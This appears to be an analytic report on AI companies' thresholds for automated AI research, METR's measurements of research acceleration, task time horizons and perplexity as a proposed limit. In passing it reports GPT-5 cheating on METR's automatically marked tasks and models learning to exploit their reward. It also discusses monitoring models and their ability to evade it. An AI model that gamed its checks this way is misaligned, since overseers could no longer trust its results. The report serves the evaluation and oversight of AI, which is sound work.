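Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies that cover the automation of AI research. Each policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Someone at the company has to decide when a threshold has been reached, often from late and partial evidence such as counts of papers and code. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company set its threshold because faster AI research could make every other danger on its list, including help with biological weapons, arrive very quickly.

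### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic has reworded its threshold several times:

| Version | Date | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | AI can "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or one year brings two years' worth of progress at the 2018–2024 average |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds with different safeguards |
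| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dramatic acceleration, described as compressing two years of AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer definition of the same threshold |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Models can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation |

These versions combine a replacement criterion, met if AI could do the researchers' jobs, with a rate criterion, met if AI progress has sped up. Anthropic said that the April revision did not significantly change the substance, but the replacement criterion became much harder to meet over the whole period. In 2024, AI had to be able to do the job of one junior employee. By July 2026, it had to be able to do the jobs of every research scientist and engineer in the company, at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic acknowledges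 in the policy that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

The July 2026 rate criterion has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" that its models' overall capabilities are improving at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be double the fastest it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.
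- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The 2024 version fixed the baseline at about 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold. The current version has no fixed number, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI.

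The consequences of crossing the threshold also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to the industry measures unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it means that crossing the threshold no longer stops anything by itself.

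### OpenAI's thresholds and its two dates

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it fully automates AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

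The lagging indicator would be met very late. Three months at five times the 2024 speed would produce as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 rate, and a company that waited that long would already have the resulting models. Doubling the rate of progress would meet Anthropic's criterion but fall far short of this one. The "High" threshold comes earlier, but OpenAI would have to judge how much an imaginary assistant would help each researcher.

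In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, adding that the company might fail completely. An intern is close to the entry-level researcher in Anthropic's old threshold. OpenAI was therefore aiming for roughly the ability that Anthropic had treated as a reason for stronger safeguards. Altman attached no test to either goal and named no outside judge, so whether the first was met depended on what OpenAI chose to call an intern.

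### Sixteen employees and one question

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored near the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous research. The scores showed that the model was good at the test tasks but not whether it could replace a researcher. Because the tests could no longer rule much out, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, describes the survey, whose most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4) within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five of the 16 participants did not initially choose it. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a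 different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR's more serious objection was to the answers the survey offered. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague within three months, they would all have chosen the lowest answer. The survey would have looked unanimous, although a 40% chance would be alarming. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people give any percentage.

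The sample of 16 was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought replacement likely, a random sample of that size would miss all of them about 18% of the time. The survey's wording may have lowered the answers further. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level that the survey was meant to rule in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but such follow-ups can correct answers that overstate the risk while missing those that understate it.

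Even a perfect survey would not have supported Anthropic's whole argument. Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't easily replace a junior researcher couldn't automate AI research, and that automation of AI research would be an early sign of automation in other fields, so the risk in every field was very low. METR thought AI research probably would be automated first but wanted an explicit argument for that claim. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing everyone. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction, the replacement criterion would not be met.

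METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field. Those months of use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company needs evidence before release, when the public hasn't yet used the model.

The review process also limited METR's independence, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it didn't veto or redact anything. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

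### Believed and measured speed-ups

METR had its own reason to distrust employees' impressions. In one trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had cut their time by about 20% (METR, 2025).

The result applied to developers using early-2025 tools on code they already knew, and it soon went out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported new data suggesting that newer AI tools do make developers faster. Returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect.

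By then, many developers were holding back the tasks where AI would help most, because they did not want to risk having to work without it. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. A trial without those tasks underestimates the benefit of AI, and the underestimate grows as the tools improve. METR could no longer treat the measured speed-up as reliable, so it set out to change the trial's design.

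Self-reports and trials can therefore err in opposite directions. Anthropic had asked heavy users of one of its models how much more productive it made them. According to a critic's summary in a LessWrong post by wunan, the median answer was twice as productive and the mean was more than three times. The critic suspected that these figures were inflated but noted that, taken at face value, they implied faster progress than the most aggressive forecasts. The 2025 trial justifies that suspicion, but it can't be used to calculate how much to correct estimates from a different group of people using a much better model.

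### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure progress itself instead of asking people about their productivity. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

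The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that places many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4× |
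| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

The figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier results were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR did not settle which. Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could describe the data as a single jump when Mythos was released, with progress otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend, so outsiders were less able than the company to see the acceleration.

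METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's estimates to mean that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Assigning 80% of a doubling to AI gives this figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. A 1.7-fold speed-up would not by itself rule out that the threshold has been met, because Anthropic requires only that automation account for a substantial part of the doubling.

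The choice of baseline matters more. METR compared recent progress with an average over about nineteen months, but Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress that happened without much help from AI. If that progress had been 1.2 times as fast as METR's average, an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. People who accept every figure in the table could therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic had met its criterion.

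METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help any competitor. But the public evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence behind METR's conclusion, and outsiders can rely on the redacted part only if they trust METR.

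METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

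The measurements here are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a public statement of "less than 2" was accurate but misleading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

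### Why doubled progress needs much faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought that the threshold had already been crossed. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she also explains why a doubling of progress implies a far larger speed-up of the people doing the research:

1. Progress comes from computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must make up the whole difference. Cotra estimates that they must improve two to three times as fast.
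2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. Keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work, so after several months the necessary speed-up might be about ten times.

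Cotra notes that Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to her estimate of about ten. METR's developer trial is a reason to give that agreement little weight. Thomas Kwa estimated a speed-up of only about 2.5 times for the second quarter of 2026 from Anthropic's code output, so either researchers sped up enormously by October or at least one of these models is wrong. Cotra's result is very sensitive to its inputs because the second step involves squaring, and she says that substantially more or less than ten is plausible.

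### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic announced its own decision in the documents for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, the amended filing added that this had already happened and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than by what it had observed from current ones. It also dropped a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

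One day earlier, Anthropic had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the card is about one model, while the filing is about the company's direction. Anthropic also wrote in the card that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers, so the declaration is based entirely on the rate criterion.

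Anthropic uses expectations because much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is finished and the company is working on later models. If Anthropic waited for certainty, it would find that the threshold had been met only after the fact. That is a good reason, and the policy had allowed for expected progress since at least July, so Anthropic did not add the option when it needed it.

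Outsiders can't assess this expectation. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also kept forecasts for future models out of METR's assessment. Companies have a motive to declare a threshold early in a prospectus, because investors can sue over risks it fails to mention, but a motive to declare it late in a risk report that could delay a product.

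Anthropic had already planned what it would do once it met the threshold. It intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment and externally reviewed reports on all of this. According to the filing, Anthropic was still assessing the data and their implications. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow its improvement of AI. The threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down alone.

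### Whether either criterion can trigger in time

A threshold that requires AI to be able to replace the entire research staff will probably be met too late. AI can do most of the work in most jobs long before it can do everyone's job, and progress speeds up along the way. The threshold can be met before this acceleration only if the ability arrives all at once. The old entry-level threshold was more likely to be met in time, since AI can replace one junior researcher earlier. But Anthropic had no convincing way to test for that once its task suites had reached their ceiling, and a survey that asks for forecasts is subject to the forecasters' errors.

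Asking about the rate avoids having to know which jobs matter. It measures the consequence that makes automation dangerous, and it counts partial automation. It also gives a graded reading: 1.5 is informative even if the trigger is 2. What it loses is a clear link to AI's contribution. Using the policy's example of threefold growth in computing power and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, several different changes affect the rate as follows:

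| Change | Computing power, per year | Algorithms, per year | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 3× | 1 |
| Algorithms progress twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 1.5 |
| The same, while growth in computing power halves | 1.7× | 9× | 1.25 |
| Algorithms progress three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 2 |
| Computing power grows three times as fast | 27× | 3× | 2 |

AI could double the pace of algorithmic progress without the company reaching the threshold, and a shortage of chips would hide even more of the change. In the last row, the rate doubles without any automation. Anthropic's condition about causes excludes that case, but applying it requires the kind of evidence METR was least certain about.

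The delay can also be long. Suppose the rate of progress doubles overnight and an evaluator measures the average over the previous twelve months. After six months the average is 1.5, and it reaches 2 only after a full year. If the rate instead rises steadily from 1 to 3 over a year, the average reaches 2 when the current rate is already 3. A shorter period reduces the delay but contains fewer models, which makes the estimate noisier. Cotra argues that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On that schedule, an evaluator using a twelve-month average would confirm the doubling at about the time it became too late to act on it.

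An expected doubling can trigger a threshold earlier than either measurement would, but forecasts can be too high or too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, far below METR's estimate. A forecast can be checked afterwards if it includes an amount and a date. Anthropic's declaration includes neither, so even if progress slows in 2027, nobody outside the company will be able to show that the expectation was wrong.

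## Time horizons and perplexity as measures built for tracking

Tracking how fast AI is improving requires a measure that keeps rising after models become good, and most test scores don't. Understanding AI traces this for MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020. GPT-2 scored 32%, not much better than guessing, and GPT-3 scored 44%. GPT-4 had reached 86% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores can't go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

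Two other measures have no pass mark and no maximum score. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a task length, and tasks can always be made longer. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The calculation, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, has four steps:

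1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program usually marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.
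4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

The tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours. One task, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours.

METR (2026) defines the curve as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the predicted success rate, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 1/2), and β is the steepness of the curve. METR fits h and β to the passes and failures, giving less weight to tasks that have many closely related tasks in the collection.

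Take Anthropic's Opus 4.6, for which METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6. For a task of one hour, (1/12)^0.6 is 0.225, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.225, or 82%. The same formula gives the other rows:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
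| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do 12 hours of work. On this curve, it fails nearly one in five of the tasks that take a person an hour. It also doesn't mean that the model works unattended for 12 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a given task can be much higher or lower. Of the tasks near its horizon of a little over two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

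Each task is still scored all or nothing, as The Last Ones was before AISI counted its steps. The score rises gradually because there are many tasks of different lengths, and a better model begins to pass some that were just beyond the previous one. This avoids a long flat stretch at the bottom of the score without anyone having to guess which intermediate steps a successful model would take.

### How fast the horizon has grown

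METR found in its original data that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and about two hours for OpenAI's o3. That is a 3,600-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years.

Growth then sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 40% acceleration in METR's series starting in October 2024. Epoch's own index, built from many benchmarks, shows a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, used it to calculate that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024, or doubling every 7.5 months.

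The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November. METR then published results from a longer set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months and says models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that pace continued, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2027, rather than in 2030 as METR's original trend had suggested.

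Forecasters who knew the series well were too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a longest horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by March. METR measured a horizon of a working week, which is near the top of her range, but on a different set of tasks.

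The growth rate is much more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

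If METR's testers were twice as slow as the people they represent, every task would look twice as long and every horizon would be double its true value. The doubling time would not change, because it depends only on the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's, which would stay the same.

Errors that grow with task length don't cancel in this way. Suppose the measured time horizon of a model series rises from 2 hours to 16 in a year, doubling every four months. If the long tasks really take half as long as METR thinks, the horizon only reached 8 hours and doubled every six months. Such errors are plausible because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Its estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more, and the lengths of the tasks that look longest in noisy data tend to be overestimated.

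### Mythos Preview and the end of the task list

Although the horizon has no maximum, the length of the available tasks limits how far it can be measured. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*, only five of the 228 tasks were very long. None took longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval was far beyond any task METR had tested. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

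With only five tasks, a single result can change the estimated horizon a lot. If the only evidence were five tasks of 20 hours each, and β were 0.6 as before, a model that passed two would have an estimated horizon of about 10 hours, while a model that passed three would have one of about 39 hours. METR's actual fit also uses the shorter tasks, which reduces the problem, but those tasks can't show how far beyond 16 hours a model's ability extends.

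The published figure of 16 hours was also for an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic's index of general ability implied a horizon of 40.3 hours for the launch version, though METR's tasks could not have confirmed or refuted that estimate. Anyone who took the 16 hours for the launch version would probably have underestimated the jump.

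Near the ceiling, the time horizon also depends too much on the shape of the curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. The original curve had to be shallow to account for a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper. The 50% horizon therefore failed a basic requirement for tracking progress, that more ability must not lower the score. The 80% horizon moved in the right direction, nearly doubling.

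METR found other weaknesses in the same analysis. Excluding the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Allowing for noise in the human times would lower the figure by roughly 25 to 40%, while ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. These corrections mostly stay within METR's stated interval, which for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

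METR responds to the ceiling by writing longer tasks, as it did for the November update, but this gets harder each time. A commenter in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that several researcher-years went into an incomplete set of human times for the existing tasks. The commenter expects the effort to grow exponentially while the tasks become less valid, partly because most work that takes more than 16 hours is not self-contained. A person who spends a month on a project normally talks to colleagues and revises the goal.

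### Passing the checks and producing usable work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Critics object that most work is not like this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes this objection and describes how people share METR's chart as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the professional workforce.

METR accepts much of the objection. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since an employee who already knows the project would be faster. METR (2026) also lists the limitation that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, so it was still far from passing Wozniak's coffee test even though it could already do an hour or more of programming.

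The long tasks may also differ from the short ones in more than length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that the short tasks are mostly easy and general, such as a web search, while the long ones need specialist knowledge of machine learning. If so, a model that learned more machine learning would get a longer time horizon without getting better at long tasks in other fields.

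Automatic marking also lets models pass without doing the work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of GPT-5 cheating during METR's 2025 evaluation. METR now uses language models, keywords and human readers to search attempts for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the score. Cheating that nobody notices can still count as success.

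Training is harder to correct for. AI companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high marks. Any task that a program can mark could also be used for training. METR concedes that to write checkable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities, it would essentially have to build more realistic training material than the AI companies do. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which included the time horizons of the best models of 2025, and that the topics of these tasks were public. A company could prepare for them, perhaps without meaning to. One reply is that the exponential trend also rests on six years of earlier models and appears in other data sets. This is a good reply to the concern about those 14 tasks, but a weaker one if companies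 train on checkable tasks of every kind.

METR studied whether solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified are also useful. The benchmark is a set of programming problems from real open-source projects, and automated tests check whether a model's solution works. People who maintain such projects rejected about half of the passing solutions they reviewed, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. In related work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole.

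Suppose maintainers would also reject half of the passing work on METR's own tasks, whatever the length. Opus 4.6 would then produce usable work on 41% of one-hour tasks instead of 82%. It would have no 50% horizon for usable work, because even a perfect pass rate would leave only half the work usable. If the rejected share stayed at half as models improved, the length at which a quarter of the work is usable would still double as fast as METR's horizon. If models got better at satisfying automated tests but not at satisfying maintainers, the rejected share would rise, and METR's chart would overstate progress. A single comparison can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to repeat the human review as models improve, as translation researchers do with their metrics.

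The November update began to cover work that no program can grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they suggest that a model can have a week-long time horizon on checkable work and still do poorly on work that needs the judgement research requires.

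### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, so it doesn't depend on tasks. The model reads a text one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It predicts well if it gives the actual next token a high probability.

Suppose a model gave four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The number of bits needed to store a token is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability, so these tokens need 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits, so it is 4 here. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. They would then need 1, 1, 2 and 1 bits, an average of 1.25, for a perplexity of about 2.4.

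The better model can also store the text in 5 bits instead of 8, so predicting text and compressing it are the same skill. The average is called the cross-entropy loss, usually shortened to "loss", and researchers tend to calculate it with natural logarithms. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order.

Language models learn by reducing this loss on huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from this one process, and that tracking better compressors is key to understanding AI's advances (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). As a measure of progress, loss improves smoothly where all-or-nothing scores jump, needs no human testers, and never runs out of tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool because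 it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### A proposed limit on AI

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, every AI company would accept the same series of limits, defined partly by loss, and stay within each limit until it could understand and monitor AI well enough.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can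 get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity fits badly with limits that are relative to people, because its scale has no human reference point. A person can understand a novel without being able to state a probability for each next word, so no particular loss corresponds to human-level understanding. A time horizon is at least a number of human working hours.

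Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The most basic is that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards and teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures, which compare loss with AECI, Anthropic's index of general ability:

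| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but their index rises by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Tracking only the loss would have missed this progress.

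In defense of perplexity, AECI is built from benchmarks, and reinforcement learning helps most on the checkable problems they contain, so some of the 22 points may not carry over to other work. But o3 would still not be weaker than GPT-4o after any reasonable discount, and a limit meant to prevent danger has to account for gains in programming even if they are narrower than they look. Time horizons have roughly the opposite bias from perplexity, since they mostly measure the checkable tasks that reinforcement learning improves most.

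Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the evaluation. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on prose and 0.6 on computer code. Its loss is 0.80 on a test text that is half prose and half code, and 0.92 on one that is 80% prose. That difference, for the same model, is more than four times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in Kaplan's figures. Companies currently measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of their curves, not the levels, and a common limit would require every company to use the same test.

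A limit on loss also gives companies a reason to score badly. A team competing for a prize has to find a trick that raises its score, but a company that must keep its loss above a certain level only has to make its model look worse, which is always easier. For example, it could train on text less like the test and lose little of the ability it cares about.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which it wouldn't restrict, and that this could be more dangerous. o3 shows how much a company can improve a model while its loss stays nearly constant. The danger plausibly arises because reinforcement learning rewards results, so models can learn to exploit whatever decides the reward, as GPT-5 exploited METR's scoring. The limit would then slow pretraining, which is the easiest part of training to measure, and speed up reinforcement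 learning.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki had already proposed combining loss with other measurements, and Kaplan wants to share data and to track general ability alongside the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Adding measures makes gaming harder, but it also brings back the question of how to weight them, because somebody has to decide what happens when loss stays flat and the other measures rise.

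### The Hutter Prize reconsidered

The Hutter Prize for text compression uses almost the same measure. In the discussion of Goertzel and Wigmore's 2011 post, Goertzel doubted that it could track progress, because people could game small gains and there might be no feasible steps from small gains to dramatic ones.

He was wrong about the steps. Companies trained larger predictors on more text, and each generation compressed text better and could do more. The path from small improvements in prediction to models that write software turned out to be fairly continuous, and the loss declined throughout. Perplexity has about the best record of any AI progress metric, and nobody could have predicted that from its definition.

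Goertzel's remark about small gains holds up much better. A compressor that has learned the quirks of one text scores better without any wider ability, and the example with prose and code shows that changing the test can affect the score more than a real improvement does. A large fall in loss on varied text the model has never seen is hard to fake, but a fall of 1% is weak evidence, and a precise numerical limit would make companies argue over differences of about that size.

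### Questions that no reading on either scale answers

Neither scale marks the point at which AI can do a researcher's job. METR notes that a horizon of three years could mean that a model can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. Its tasks included no extended work with other people, so its results don't show which. Company thresholds for automated research concern how much AI speeds up research. To convert a horizon into that speed-up, METR would also need to know how long people spend instructing the model, checking its output and fixing its mistakes.

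Time horizons are also hard to measure at high reliability. The 99% horizon matters for work in which one failure in a hundred is too many, and METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. Almost none of those tasks could be broken. If 2% were, even a perfect model would pass only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

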